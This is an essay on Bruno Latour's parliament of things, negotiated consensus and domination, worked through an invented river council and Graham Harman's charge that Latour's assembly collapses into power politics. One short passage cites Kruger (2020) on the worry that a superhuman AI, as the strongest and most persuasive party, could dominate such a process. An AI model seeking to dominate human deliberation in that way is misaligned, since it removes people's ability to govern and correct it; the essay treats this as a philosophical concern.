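# Negotiated consensus and power politics: can a deliberative process resist domination by its most capable member?

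## The question and the terms it needs

In negotiated consensus, the parties affected by a decision talk until they reach terms they all accept, and nobody outside the talks has the standing to overrule the result. Treaty conferences and many standards bodies work roughly this way. The method is attractive because people who accepted a decision have less ground for complaint than people who had one handed down to them. But if decisions belong to whoever can win the others over, what protects the other parties when one member can always do so?

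Most political systems rely on a higher authority to prevent domination. A court can strike down a deal, a constitution can put certain matters beyond the reach of any majority, or an expert body can report that the facts rule a proposal out. A process that recognises no higher authority cannot use these safeguards without becoming a different kind of process. Its protections have to come from the rules of the talks or the distribution of power among the parties, and a strong enough party may be able to change both.

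### Latour and the representation of non-humans

The French sociologist and philosopher Bruno Latour (1947–2022) gave negotiated consensus one of its most radical forms. He began by studying how laboratory scientists establish facts, and he helped to found actor-network theory, a school of sociology that explains how groups form and last by tracing the ties among people, tools, organisms and documents. In *Reassembling the Social*, Latour dates the school's real start to three studies of the 1980s that treated microbes, scallops, rocks and ships as actors. He used the word *actant* for anything, human or not, that makes a difference to what others do. A speed bump is an actant because drivers slow down for it. Viruses and finance ministers are actants too. He called the whole association of humans and non-humans the *collective*, preferring the word to "society", which suggested to him that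 somebody had already closed the membership.

Most actants cannot attend a meeting, so a spokesperson attends for them, such as a biologist for a fish population or a delegate for voters. Latour's *Outline of a Parliament of Things* (2018, written in 1994) argues that these two jobs are more alike than they look. In both, someone speaks for silent constituents, and opponents can ask whether the speaker has a mandate and reports the constituents faithfully. Non-humans can even, in a sense, contradict what people say about them. *The Parliament of Things and the Anthropocene* (Simons, 2017) retells how behaviourists put a raven in a Skinner box, a cage in which an animal works levers. The raven ignored the levers and destroyed the box. The experimenters went back to pigeons, though they could have concluded that their equipment was poorly suited to studying ravens.

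Latour wanted non-humans represented in politics for a practical reason. As he described the usual arrangement, elected members debate values inside parliament, experts state the facts from outside, and the officials who carry messages between them can pass off a political choice as a technical finding. One of his examples was the clearing of the Amazon for pasture. In the 1950s a soil scientist ran successful trials, generalised from them to the entire basin, and tried to persuade politicians that poor forest land could become lasting pasture. The trial plots happened to have unusually good soil, and no developer has found similar soil since. Other soil scientists disputed the methods of clearing, but the dispute stayed within science, where politicians could not easily follow it. Latour wanted the rival scientists, the politicians and the administrators in one forum, which he called the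 parliament of things, where each would speak openly for somebody or something. Simons adds that readers tend to focus on the "things" and neglect the "parliament", although the aim was better institutions for negotiating and did not require anyone to believe that non-humans hold opinions.

In the same text, Latour distinguished those whom a forum excludes from those whom it outvotes. The excluded are absent and always in the wrong, whereas a minority is present and can become a majority again by growing, persuading and rebuilding its alliances. On this view, losing is tolerable because it is temporary, which would no longer be true if one party could win every time.

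Latour meant his process to avoid two ways of cutting a negotiation short. Graham Harman, a philosopher who has written two books on Latour, calls one of them truth politics, in which somebody claims to know the truth to which society should conform. The other is power politics, in which strength decides the outcome and no higher standard applies. Harman and others suspect that Latour's process, taken to its logical conclusion, falls back into power politics.

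Kruger (2020), in *Nature, Culture, AI and the Common Good*, raised that suspicion about superhuman AI, meaning AI more capable than any human at nearly all tasks, including persuasion and planning. Kruger wrote that if politics consists of gathering support and pressing others into service, "the interest of the strongest, most convincing will prevail". A superhuman AI might well be both the strongest and the most convincing participant.

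### An invented river council

A much smaller, invented case is easier to reason about. A river council has three members: a group of farming towns, a salmon run represented by biologists, and the company that operates the dams. The council meets once a year to decide when the operator will release the water behind the dams. The year's supply is 100 units. The towns want as much as possible in summer, for irrigation. The biologists want a large release in spring, when young salmon travel to the sea. The operator would rather save the water for winter, when electricity prices are highest.

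A schedule takes effect only if all three members accept it. If they don't agree, the operator runs the dams as its licence permits, which means 20 units in summer, nothing extra in spring and 80 units in winter. But the operator needs the towns' land for a new power line, and the biologists' support would make its next licence easier to get.

The river council's members, numbers and rules are made up, but bodies of roughly this type exist. In *To Modernize or to Ecologize, that is the Question*, Latour (1998) drew on a case study of institutions that French law had recently created, which he likened to "local parliaments of water".

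### Reasons, offers and threats

The council's members can reach a decision by deliberation, in which they exchange reasons meant to change minds, or by bargaining, in which they exchange offers and threats while each party's aims stay the same. The contrast comes from the political theorist Jon Elster, whose *Arguing and Bargaining in Two Constituent Assemblies* (2000) applied it to the making of constitutions. Listeners judge an argument by whether it is valid, and a threat by whether it is credible, meaning that the speaker could and would carry it out. A credible threat usually rests on resources outside the meeting room, such as an army, a bank balance or a dam.

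In practice, the same sentence can be a reason or a threat, and the minutes of a meeting would not show which. Suppose the operator's delegate tells the council that without more winter revenue the company will stop maintaining the fish ladder, the stepped channel by which adult salmon climb past a dam. If the delegate is reporting the state of the company's accounts, this is a reason, and the biologists can ask to see the accounts. But it is a threat if the delegate is announcing what the company will choose to do after losing the argument, and the accounts are then irrelevant.

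A *stronger party* has better fallbacks, more resources or greater skill than another party. A fallback is what a party gets if the talks fail, and bargaining theorists call the set of everyone's fallbacks the disagreement point. A party can be stronger in one respect and weaker in another. The biologists, for example, may argue better than anyone else in the room and still have the worst fallback of the three parties. Latour explained lasting inequalities of strength by pointing to objects. In his account, power lasts longer and reaches further when it is exercised through things that work without rest, as a dam does.

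A *dominant party* is strong enough to get its way against all the others combined. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) reports an observation by the political theorist Keith Dowding that for any individual, some coalition of other people could stop that individual from acting. Dowding raised this as a problem, since it seems to put everyone under everyone else's power. It is also reassuring, because it means that even the strongest person in an ordinary group has to worry about the rest. A dominant party differs from a merely stronger one because no coalition can stop it, which makes it an exception to Dowding's observation.

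Coalitions also have to form before they can stop anyone. The same Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article distinguishes a group that could act together from a "latent team", whose members have already solved, or are about to solve, their coordination problem. If the towns and the biologists could jointly block the power line and the licence but neither trusts the other to hold firm, the operator can behave for years as though it were dominant.

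### Domination without interference

Philosophers in the republican tradition use "domination" to mean being subject to another's power to interfere at will, whether or not that power is used. The standard illustration is a slaveholder who happens to be kind or lazy. The enslaved person may never be ordered or struck but is still unfree, because their treatment depends on the slaveholder's mood. *Does a Mugger Dominate?* quotes a definition from Philip Pettit, who did much to revive this tradition. It sets three conditions: the powerful party has the capacity to interfere, can do so on an arbitrary basis, and can do so in certain choices that the other party is in a position to make. Domination comes in degrees, so the operator can dominate the towns over summer water without controlling anything else about them.

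Republican theorists would say that the operator cannot dominate the salmon. On their view, only agents, meaning beings that act intentionally on beliefs and desires, can dominate or be dominated, and a drought or a disease dominates people only as a figure of speech. Latour's actants are a much wider class. In his terms, the operator's power to destroy the salmon run is a matter between two members of the collective, but strictly speaking, only the towns and the biologists can make the republican complaint of domination.

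A second account ties domination more closely to how the powerful party makes its decisions. *Re[Public]an Reasons*, a dissertation on political legitimacy, starts from what it calls "impositional" power, which is enough power to make refusing to cooperate worse for the other side than cooperating, across a wide range of things that cooperation might involve. Such power amounts to domination to the extent that its holder uses it in "deliberative isolation", guided only by its own sense of what is best. The two accounts can lead to different conclusions about a body like the river council. On the second account, an operator that has to hear the towns out and take their reasons into account dominates them less, even if it still controls the dams. If domination is instead the capacity to interfere at will, hearings help only when they bind the operator.

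### Why everyone can say yes

One member can dominate a group even when every member has a veto and the vote is unanimous. In one possible meeting of the river council, the operator proposes 25 units in summer, 10 in spring and 65 in winter, in return for the land and the biologists' support. The towns dislike the schedule but accept it because 25 is more than the 20 they would get otherwise. The biologists accept because they would otherwise get nothing. The operator gives up 15 units of winter water and gets its power line. All three vote in favour, and all are better off than if the talks had failed.

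If one clause in the licence were changed so that the operator had to release 50 units in summer whenever the council failed to agree, the towns would reject the same proposal at once. The crops, the fish, the speeches and the rule that everyone must consent are the same in both versions. Only the consequences of refusing differ. A unanimous vote shows that each member preferred the agreement to its own fallback. It doesn't show how those fallbacks came about, and if one party controls the others' fallbacks, it can use that power to set the terms of an agreement that everyone votes for.

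This can happen without the operator threatening anyone, because the towns know the terms of the licence. A delegate who wants to ask for 60 units works out beforehand that the operator would walk away, and so asks for 27. An observer would see a polite meeting, modest requests and a quick vote. The republican definition is meant to capture this unused power.

### Three ways for the operator to prevail

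The operator could get the schedule it wants by having a better fallback, not needing the others, or having the better argument. These work on different things, but they can occur together, and one may support another, as when income from the dams pays for the experts who make the argument.

Even with a better fallback, the operator has something to gain from a deal, because it wants the land and the support. But if the meeting fails, the operator faces a delay on the power line while the towns lose much of a harvest, so only the operator can wait. Its strength shifts the terms of the bargain in its favor, but it still has a reason to negotiate, and the others keep whatever leverage the power line gives them.

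Suppose instead that the power line is already standing and the licence has forty years to run. The operator's fallback is now as good as anything the council could offer it. The towns cannot bargain for more summer water because they have nothing the company wants, and threatening to walk out would not help because the company would be slightly better off if they left. The delegate may still attend out of habit or for appearances, but bargaining has stopped, and deliberation continues only if the operator cares about the reasons it hears.

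An advantage in argument can remain after every other advantage is removed. Suppose the towns have their guaranteed 50 units and the operator again depends on all the signatures. The company employs forty hydrologists and a legal department, while the towns send two farmers and a part-time clerk. The company's delegate uses charts to persuade the towns' representatives that modern irrigation needs only 25 units, and they vote accordingly, with no threat spoken or implied.

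It is hard to say whether the operator has dominated anyone in this last case. It has not interfered with anyone's choices in the ordinary sense, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some theories of domination also cover the power to project a view of the world that favours the powerful and keeps others from seeing the world on their own terms. Much seems to depend on whether 25 units really is enough. If it is, the farmers have learned something, and deliberation has worked as it should. If it is not, they have agreed to give up half their water because nobody on their side could find the mistake. When they vote, the farmers cannot tell which of these has happened.

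## How Latour's assembly of humans and non-humans is meant to work

Farmers who cannot check the operator's charts might call in an independent expert to establish how much water irrigation needs, leaving the council to argue about what it wants. Latour opposed this division of labour. In *Politics of Nature* (2004; first published in French in 1999), he described nature as a constitutional arrangement that makes political life impossible, and asked what politics would look like without it. The book contains his fullest account of how an assembly of humans and non-humans would reach decisions.

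### Facts and values

Latour traced the arrangement back to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners take shadows for reality until one of them gets out. Andersen and Nielsen (2010) explain in *Vi har aldrig været politiske!* that, in his reading, politics takes place inside the cave, among people with no access to the reality outside, where there is no politics. Only scientists can pass between the cave and the outside. When they return with facts, their word ends the discussion and can exclude people and things that nobody has heard yet.

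The role is awkward for scientists too. Latour recounts an exchange from the mad-cow crisis (p. 111 of the English edition), when researchers had not established whether prions, a type of misfolded protein, caused the disease. President Jacques Chirac told a leading expert to face up to his responsibilities and say whether they did. The expert replied that he was facing up to them, and that he did not know.

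Latour thought that "fact" and "value" each have two meanings. People use "fact" both for something odd that has just turned up in a laboratory, when nobody can say how serious it is, and for something so well established that textbook writers and equipment designers take it for granted. A question of values may be about who deserves a hearing or about which of several good things should come first. Latour separated these four meanings and regrouped them into a procedure.

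Andersen and Nielsen point out that the old distinction has a legitimate use, which is to tell science from ideology. A farmer who suspects that the operator's charts are propaganda would want to be able to say so. Latour answered that politics now involves so many mixtures of science and society that pretending the distinction is absolute does more harm than good. He kept the distinction but allowed the collective to make it only at the end of the process. The farmers would therefore have to rely on the process to expose a bad chart.

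### Who speaks, who acts and what is real

An assembly that has not already sorted the world into nature and society cannot know at the outset who its members are. Philobiblon's *Notes from Bruno Latour Politics and Nature*, which transcribe parts of the book's closing summary, set out the three matters that Latour left open (pp. 232–233).

Latour began with the question of who speaks, and argued that the assembly should doubt every spokesperson, whether they represent humans or non-humans. Janicka (2020), in *Who Can Speak?*, quotes his reason from page 68: nothing speaks unaided, "not even humans", because every speaker depends on some other person or thing. Voters speak through ballots and delegates, and a river can speak through instruments. After an accident at a zinc works released heavy metals into the French river Lot in 1986, researchers in Bordeaux ran river water through aquariums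 of molluscs, small fish and algae, and judged its quality by how these organisms fared. Andersen and Nielsen describe the set-up, which was later shown in an exhibition that Latour helped to curate.

The French philosopher Jacques Rancière doubted that representing non-humans is like representing people. People can disown their representatives, as protesters in Madrid did when they declared "you don't represent us", but wolves and sheep cannot. Latour later wrote that the real fiction is believing that people could take water's interests into account without some human to voice them. Janicka adds that humans, too, need supporting institutions to make themselves heard. These replies show that a river needs spokespersons, but they do not give the salmon a way to dismiss the biologists who speak for them, so somebody else has to notice when the biologists represent the salmon badly.

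Latour also left open who acts. He attributed the capacity to act to associations of humans and non-humans, so if the salmon decline, the assembly considers turbines, warm water, electricity prices and the licence together. His test of what is real was recalcitrance, the way things resist what people say about them or try to do with them. He called any candidate for a place in the collective a *proposition*, which becomes better articulated as people learn how it reacts in more situations.

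### Two powers and four requirements

The assembly handles propositions through two separate powers. The power to take into account deals with the question "How many are we?", and the power to arrange in rank order deals with "Can we live together?" Each power must meet two requirements, one kept from the old idea of a fact and one from the old idea of a value.

| Requirement | Salvaged from | Power | What the assembly has to do |
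|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | Fact | To take into account | Attend to signs of something new before anyone can say what it is |
| Consultation | Value | To take into account | Find those concerned and hear them before closing the discussion |
| Hierarchy | Value | To arrange in rank order | Weigh the newcomers against existing members and look for an order that can hold them all |
| Institution | Fact | To arrange in rank order | Treat the result as settled, so that others can build on it |

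Latour located the moral questions in ranking. His example on page 107 is the Kyoto climate conference, which had to decide how much the health of the American economy mattered compared with the Earth's climate. He put both on one list, although an economist would measure one and a climate scientist the other.

A collective can also leave people out. Nehrlich (2005), in *Politics of Nature part 2*, quotes a passage from page 124 about the eight thousand people who were then dying on French roads each year. France had in effect ranked fast cars and alcohol above their lives. No assembly had voted for that ranking, and Nehrlich values Latour's procedure for making people state such trade-offs openly. The procedure would not necessarily have saved the eight thousand, since a collective can acknowledge such deaths and still accept them.

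Institution closes discussion for a time. Once members had instituted a proposition, Latour asked them to stop disputing its place, because people cannot plant a crop or build a laboratory on the basis of a decision that anyone may reopen the next day.

In his parliamentary language, each power belongs to a different house. In *Introduction*, which opens a journal issue on Latour's politics, Seguin and Vinck (2023) report that the legal scholar Niels van Dijk reads the scheme as a two-chamber constitution meant to replace the modern one, and has tried it out on the admission of robots to the collective. Latour wanted to replace the houses of nature and society. He kept the new houses apart because people are tempted to judge whether something exists by how much trouble it would cause. A company that would have to pay for a pollutant's effects, for example, has a motive to doubt that the pollutant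 exists. Under Latour's rules, the assembly may count the expense against a claim when ranking it, but may not refuse to hear the claim because of the expense.

### The power to follow up

Because every settlement leaves something out, Latour added a third power, the power to follow up. Whoever holds it keeps track of what the collective tried, what happened and who complained, and then starts the next round. Latour treated politics as a long experiment in which a collective does well if it learns from one round to the next.

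Asbestos shows how slowly this can happen when no one is in charge of it. In the passage Nehrlich quotes from page 23, builders and manufacturers had accepted asbestos as a perfect material, inert and profitable. It took decades, and dozens of alerts and scandals, before people traced work-related cancers to it. A working power to follow up would presumably have collected those alerts from the start and brought them back to the assembly.

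Latour gave this third power to a state that "remains to be invented" (p. 235). Its authority would come from the quality of its follow-up, not from God, nature or a superior grasp of the general interest. In the passage that Philobiblon copied out, he called this follow-up "the art of governing without mastery". In a separate essay, Latour wrote that nobody in such a parliament can claim to represent the common good "once and for all". This includes the state, so it may report that an experiment went badly but may not announce the correct answer.

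### The professions and the diplomat

Scientists bring instruments and their current theories, politicians work out compromises, and economists build models that roughly estimate the trade-offs. Moralists speak for those who have no voice, including people the collective has overlooked. Each profession works at every stage, because assigning facts to the scientists and values to the moralists would have restored the division Latour was trying to remove. For instance, a moralist can point out an overlooked victim during consultation, and a scientist can suggest during ranking that a cheaper filter would make two claims compatible.

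Any of these professions can also cut the process short. A scientist may dismiss a whole line of argument as not objective, and Nehrlich gives the example of a moralist who rejects an entire undertaking if one snail dies. Politicians may hide a choice behind facts they describe as beyond dispute.

The diplomat works at the edge of the collective, with people who may not accept its terms. Replying to the sociologist Ulrich Beck in *Whose Cosmos?*, Latour (2004) distinguished a tradition that takes a single shared cosmos for granted from one in which the unity of the cosmos is still to be settled. The diplomat belongs to the second tradition, and so cannot tell the other side that nature has already decided the matter. The diplomat can, however, help each side find out which of its demands it could drop without ceasing to be itself. For example, the towns may have insisted on 50 units of summer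 water for a generation when their essential demand is a secure harvest.

Diplomats represent a side, although the philosopher Stengers observes in *Challenge of Ontological Politics* that they do not defend opinions of their own. A 2013 post on the blog Circling Squares about the diplomat in Latour's later work warns against making the figure too gentle, because historically diplomats compromised only as far as their own side's goals required. It also notes that European diplomacy developed alongside sovereign states, verified credentials and rules that the parties already accepted. If that is right, a diplomat can reach a settlement without a higher power but still needs some existing order to work within.

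### One cycle on the river council

France has held temporary assemblies of roughly this kind to discuss pollution and dams on the Garonne. Suppose the members of the invented river council have accepted the operator's schedule of 25 units of water in summer, 10 in spring and 65 in winter. That autumn, oyster growers from the estuary, who have no seat, carry a crate of dead oysters into the annual meeting.

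Nobody knows what killed the oysters. The operator's delegate suspects a disease, and the biologists suspect seawater, which moves upstream when the river runs low. Under the requirement of perplexity, the council may not dismiss the growers for lack of proof.

During consultation, the council looks for everyone and everything concerned. The growers choose a delegate, and a laboratory keeps live oysters in tanks of river water with different amounts of salt. The operator may question the tank results, and the growers may question the operator's flow records. But the operator may not yet argue that an autumn release would be too expensive, because the expense has no bearing on what killed the oysters.

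Then the council turns to ranking. The growers ask for 8 units in autumn, the towns ask for 50 in summer, the biologists ask for 20 in spring, and the operator wants to keep its 65 for winter. These claims total 143 units, but only 100 are available. No order that includes the oysters wins everyone's consent, so the council keeps the old schedule and rejects the growers' claim. Its minutes record that, for this year, the oysters count for less than irrigation, young salmon and winter electricity. The schedule is now an institution, and the towns plant according to it while the operator sells its winter power in advance.

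An official who has the power to follow up spends the next twelve months measuring salt along the river and counting dead oysters, and sets a date for review. By the review, the laboratory has shown that salt killed the oysters, and the measurements show that it has also reached a well that supplies one of the towns. The growers return with the towns' support. After another round of talks, the council agrees on 24 units in summer, 8 each in spring and autumn, and 60 in winter. The operator accepts because it still wants the towns' land for its power line.

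The growers lost, came back with better evidence and a new ally, and won. But the operator cooperated throughout. It let the official read its gauges, waited for the laboratory, and still had a reason to want a deal. The council never considered the operator's licence, which sets what happens when talks fail. Latour's rules would allow the towns to bring the licence to the council, because the collective can reconsider it like any other institution. But Latour does not explain how the council would make an unwilling operator accept the result.

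### Who enforces the guarantees

Several features of this cycle could restrain a strong member: no question may be closed without consultation, the two powers are separate, every decision is provisional, and the excluded have a right to return. The main dispute about Latour's politics is whether these features make the process more than a contest of strength conducted through parliamentary procedure. The answer depends partly on who would make the strongest member observe them.

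Commentators disagree about whether the book lays down rules. According to Seguin and Vinck, Graham Harman and the sociologist John Law see it as Latour's turn from describing politics to prescribing it, whereas Noemí Sanz Merino argues that it continues his earlier descriptive work. If Law and Harman are right, the four features are rules that someone needs to uphold, but on Sanz Merino's reading they may describe how good controversies unfold, and no one has undertaken to uphold them. Andersen and Nielsen find Latour surprisingly silent on practical arrangements and suspect that he expected existing institutions to carry on with a new understanding of their jobs.

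The ban on closing a question without consultation works only if someone can declare a discussion unfinished and stop anyone from acting on it in the meantime. On the river, the operator could release the water while the hearing continued. Someone must also pay for the consultation, since the council learned what was killing the oysters only because somebody bought tanks. Whoever decides that the list of concerned parties is complete also holds considerable power. Andersen and Nielsen notice that Latour's scheme gives some of this power to his own school of sociology, making it an "obligatory passage point" that everyone else has to go through.

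Under an ordinary constitution, a court can keep each chamber within its powers. Latour's assembly has no such court, so the professions would have to defend the separation of powers themselves. Scientists would protect their freedom to ask unwelcome questions, and politicians would protect the time needed to hear the answers. This could work well as long as neither group depends on the member it is supposed to restrain. If that member pays for the scientists' laboratory, it can influence which claims reach the council as well as how the council ranks them.

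A provisional decision protects the losers only if a later one can undo it. This is possible for an oyster bed, which growers can restock, but not for an extinct salmon run. A strong party can also press for decisions that soon become too expensive to reverse, such as a new dam or a forty-year licence, even though they formally remain open to review. The official who follows up would therefore need the right to read the operator's gauges and to set a review date that the operator cannot postpone.

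The right of the excluded to return assumes that they still exist. People killed on the roads cannot come back to the assembly, although their relatives can attend and someone can present statistics on the deaths. Rancière's objection also applies, because excluded non-humans can return only if some person takes up their case. As Latour had pointed out in 1994, an outvoted minority can look for new allies. The salmon cannot, so their return depends on biologists and moralists, who can make a strong party listen only by persuading it or by finding allies strong enough to insist.

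Each guarantee depends on the reinvented state. Latour could let the state enforce procedure without contradicting himself. He ruled out an authority that settles the substance of a dispute by appealing to a truth beyond politics, but a state can stop the operator from opening the gates early without claiming to know how much water the oysters deserve. However, a state able to overrule the strongest member must be stronger than that member, and the others would then need protection from the state. A weaker state could record the violation and publish it, which seems closer to governing without mastery, but the operator could ignore the report. Otherwise, the members would have to enforce the rules on one another, as rival countries have sometimes done. That can restrain a member that is stronger than each of the others, but not a dominant one, which by definition can defeat all of them together.

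## The charge that the assembly reduces to a contest of strength

Graham Harman's criticism of Latour, which Kruger later drew on in discussing AI, concerns both what a rule is and who enforces it. In Latour's early philosophy, rules, rights, facts and verdicts are all things that somebody's allies keep in place. An assembly built on that philosophy would struggle to restrain its strongest member and to explain what that member had done wrong.

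### Truth politics and power politics

Harman set out the criticism in *Bruno Latour: Reassembling the Political* (2014). A shorter version, *On the State of Nature* (2015), starts by sorting political positions in two ways, from Left to Right and, more importantly for Harman, between truth politics and power politics. Truth politicians on the left usually believe that all humans are equal, while those on the right believe in a permanent ranking of human types. Both blame other people's stupidity, greed or class interest when society fails to conform to this truth. Within power politics, Harman puts Machiavellian tyrants on the right and much postmodern identity politics on the left, and counts the realist school of foreign policy as a mild case.

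Harman's illustration comes from early 2015, the year after Russia seized Crimea. *The Economist* judged Vladimir Putin, describing him as an aggressor with a paranoid fear of encirclement. An analyst at Stratfor, a company that sells geopolitical forecasts, explained him by his position, describing a leader who was looking at the map, as his predecessors had for centuries, and trying to secure a vulnerable border. Harman thinks truth politics and power politics share a defect, because adherents of both assume they already know how the world works.

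Harman does not believe that strength settles everything in world affairs, either. He expects that if purely amoral doubles replaced every national leader overnight, the world map would soon change in favour of the most powerful states. If he is right, some weak states are safe partly because strong ones have scruples or want to seem to have them. Similarly, the weaker members of a negotiating body may think the rules protect them when it is really the strongest member's character that does, and they would find out only when that character changed.

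### The argument in five steps

Put as premises and a conclusion, Harman's case against the early Latour runs as follows.

1. An actor is real in so far as it affects other actors.
2. No standard stands outside the network of actors, so nobody can settle a dispute by consulting one.
3. A claim of right is therefore an actor like any other, and has effects only through the allies who take it up.
4. A right without allies has no effects, and so counts for nothing.
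5. The party with the strongest allies therefore prevails, and nobody has grounds for calling the result wrong.

Heaney's review, *Graham Harman, 'Bruno Latour'*, quotes Harman's wording of the fourth step, that on Latour's single plane "mightless right may as well not even exist". On the river council, the biologists might say that the salmon have a right to reach the sea. The operator has to reckon with this claim if anglers, a newspaper and a judge take it up, but can ignore it if nobody does.

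The last step combines a prediction, that the best-allied party will win, with a judgement, that nobody can call the result wrong. The prediction has little content unless someone can measure the strength of an alliance before the contest, because otherwise "best-allied" just means whoever won. The judgement is more serious for Latour's assembly. Many people would agree that a right needs supporters before it can change anything, but would still say that the operator violated the salmon's right in a year when no one defended it. The first two steps rule this out, because if effects are the test of reality and there is no outside standard, the salmon had no right that year for the operator to violate.

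### Trials of strength

The evidence that Latour held these premises comes mostly from *Irreductions*, the philosophical half of his book about Louis Pasteur, published in English in 1988. Latour explained that people who rejected his studies of science seemed to assume that force and reason differ in kind, so he decided to see what would follow if he dropped that assumption. "There are only trials of strength, of weakness", he wrote near the beginning of the book's numbered propositions, and three propositions later, "Whatever resists trials is real." Towards the end he added that people never bow to reason, only to force.

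Latour's trials of strength include peaceful encounters, such as a surgeon finding out whether a stitch will hold, a cook adding milk to butter and flour, and a woman calming a frightened child with a few words. An argument is also a trial, because listeners may resist it or give way, so good evidence for a spring release would add to the biologists' strength. This broad sense makes the contest less brutal than it sounds, but it also erases the difference in kind between deliberation and bargaining. In Latour's early vocabulary, a delegate who opens the company's accounts and a delegate who threatens to neglect the fish ladder are both applying force, so the towns have no reason within it to object to one more than the other.

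Latour also insisted that nobody owns strength. A ruler is powerful only because other people and things act on the ruler's behalf, and these allies "lend themselves but do not give". They can turn out to have ends of their own, and one of his examples is the concrete in a power station, which cracks. He ridiculed the idea of an absolute force that could explain, buy and command everything as a pure expression of nothingness. On this view, a dominant party is always more fragile than it appears, because any of its allies could fail it. The power station's operator, for example, depends on engineers, turbines, concrete and a licensing office.

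*Irreductions* also describes how to keep allies from defecting, which makes this less reassuring for the towns. An actor finds one ally slightly more durable than the rest and uses it to hold the others in line. With their help the actor secures further allies, until the whole arrangement runs without it. An actor also picks up regularities from the behaviour of others and tries to make them follow these as rules. An assembly's procedures would then partly reflect who won earlier contests, which is a reason to doubt them as safeguards against the winners.

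*Irreductions* is also harsher about agreement than anything in *Politics of Nature*. Latour thought that associates always misunderstand one another to some degree, and that whoever defines the association without being contradicted takes control of it. He wrote, "Where two forces proclaim themselves to be united, only one speaks." Those who stay quiet may have many reasons that never occur to the people who believe they are being obeyed. This description fits the towns' delegate who wants 60 units of water and asks for 27. The early Latour can therefore explain a false consensus well, but he has no way to say that a true one would be better.

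His purpose, however, was to help the weak: "Like Spinoza, we look cruel in order to be fair." He wrote that winners are never content with having won but also want to be right, and that this extra claim discourages everyone else. Without it, he argued, the losers would see only an array of weaknesses, which they could start to rearrange. He even called the separation of right from might a crime, because it lets good people despise strength and leave it to the wicked.

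How much this helps depends on how much of the opponent's strength is bluff. If the towns have always assumed that the operator's schedule is the only efficient one, they will benefit from seeing that the operator is just a company with a dam and a licence that some officials signed. They might then talk to the officials. But if the officials are loyal to the operator and the licence is sound, the towns will only understand better why they lose.

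### Early, middle and late Latour

Harman divides Latour's career into three periods and describes the early Latour, up to 1991, as an ardent follower of Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century philosopher who wanted to end civil war by allowing no appeal above the sovereign. Latour kept this ban but added objects to Hobbes's account of society. In Harman's summary, houses, bank accounts, wedding rings and identity cards give human society a stability that people could not give it alone. The early Latour despised truth politics as the moralising of people who had not taken the trouble to win.

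Objects do almost the opposite in the middle period, the time of *Politics of Nature*, when they disturb settlements that people had thought complete. The collective now has to admit that it does not know what will turn up next, which Harman compares to Socrates' admission of ignorance. Heaney points out that this ignorance is about how actors will behave in combinations that have not occurred yet, since Latour did not think that a hidden truth lay behind appearances.

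In *An Inquiry into Modes of Existence* (2012), Latour gave up the single plane. He treated politics as one mode of existence beside law, religion, morality and others, each with its own way of being true or false. In this scheme, a political act is true if it extends the collective to include whatever had disrupted it. This seems to weaken the third step of the argument more than anything Latour had written before. If law and morality have their own tests, a claim could lose politically and still be sound in law or morals. The salmon's right would then exist even in the year when nobody defended it, although the right alone would not get any water released.

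Harman also values Latour's list of five senses of "political", which follow an issue from its emergence to its disappearance into routine. In Pasteur's day the origin of illness was a largely political dispute. It later became a matter for health officials, until the anti-vaccine movement made it political again. Routine suits whoever gained from the original settlement. The operator's licence is at the routine stage, since it shapes every vote of the river council and nobody has it on the agenda.

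Harman thinks Latour spent his career trying to escape Hobbes and only partly succeeded. In his view, the merging of politics with reality "haunts" Latour, who remained too fond of doing without outside standards. Heaney agrees that Latour's middle period refined this tendency without rejecting it, but complains that Harman never properly explains why anyone should worry about it. One reason to worry is that if courts, instruments and consciences are all parties to a dispute, the weaker side has nothing outside the dispute to appeal to.

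Harman says that the early Latour treated politics as a metaphor for reality, and that the later work was a long attempt to recover from that mistake. A reviewer in *Political Theory* objected that this story is plausible only because Harman leaves out a 1983 essay, "Give Me a Laboratory and I Will Raise the World", on the political organisation of modern societies. On the reviewer's account, Latour moved from politics to the theory of reality, the reverse of what Harman describes. If so, there is good reason to treat the sweeping propositions of *Irreductions* as a later generalisation, which a reader could drop while keeping the studies of laboratories. The objection does less damage to the argument itself, because Latour asserted the premises whichever interest came first, and the question is whether his assembly can do without them.

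### "No, Hobbes was wrong"

Harman dates the turn away from Hobbes to one blunt sentence in Latour's *We Have Never Been Modern* (1991). The sentence answers two historians, Steven Shapin and Simon Schaffer, who had studied a quarrel between Hobbes and the chemist Robert Boyle. Boyle had built an expensive, leaky air pump. He invited well-to-do gentlemen to watch what happened inside its glass chamber and relied on their testimony to establish the facts. Hobbes was appalled that a private club claimed to speak for nature, because he had worked to abolish every authority to which rebels could appeal against the sovereign. He also held, on general grounds, that an invisible ether filled all space. Boyle put a chicken feather in the chamber to detect the ether wind, and when the feather did not move, he concluded that there was none.

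Shapin and Schaffer ended their book by siding with Hobbes, arguing that people make knowledge just as they make states. Latour replied, "No, Hobbes was wrong", objecting to the equation of knowledge with power. Shapin and Schaffer had carefully shown how Boyle and his colleagues constructed a fact, but had then explained that fact by "power" and "interest" without examining how those concepts were constructed. Hobbes had given both words their modern meaning, and Latour thought the concepts were at least as artificial as the air pump.

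In context, the sentence supports a narrower point than the conversion Harman sees in it. It does count against the idea that strength explains every outcome, since royal favour could not have moved the feather, and neither could Hobbes's denunciation of Boyle to the English government, which Harman mentions. Yet Latour added that Boyle's results spread only as fast as people built pumps and learned to use them, and that no science leaves the network of its own practice. Boyle's witnesses also had to be gentlemen, and the technicians who worked the pump did not count as witnesses. So a strong party can often decide whether anyone has the means and standing to run an honest experiment, even though it cannot decide the result.

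### Socrates, Callicles and the people of Athens

Latour's most direct attack on the choice between truth and power is a reading of Plato's *Gorgias*. Socrates argues with two teachers of rhetoric, Gorgias and Polus, and then with Callicles, a young aristocrat about to enter politics. Callicles maintains that superior people should, by nature, rule the rest and have more than them. Socrates defeats him, and generations of readers have seen the dialogue as a victory of right over might. Latour (1997), in *Socrates' and Callicles' Settlement, or the Invention of the Impossible Body Politic*, argued that Plato had rigged the debate, because the two men agree on everything that matters and both oppose the people of Athens.

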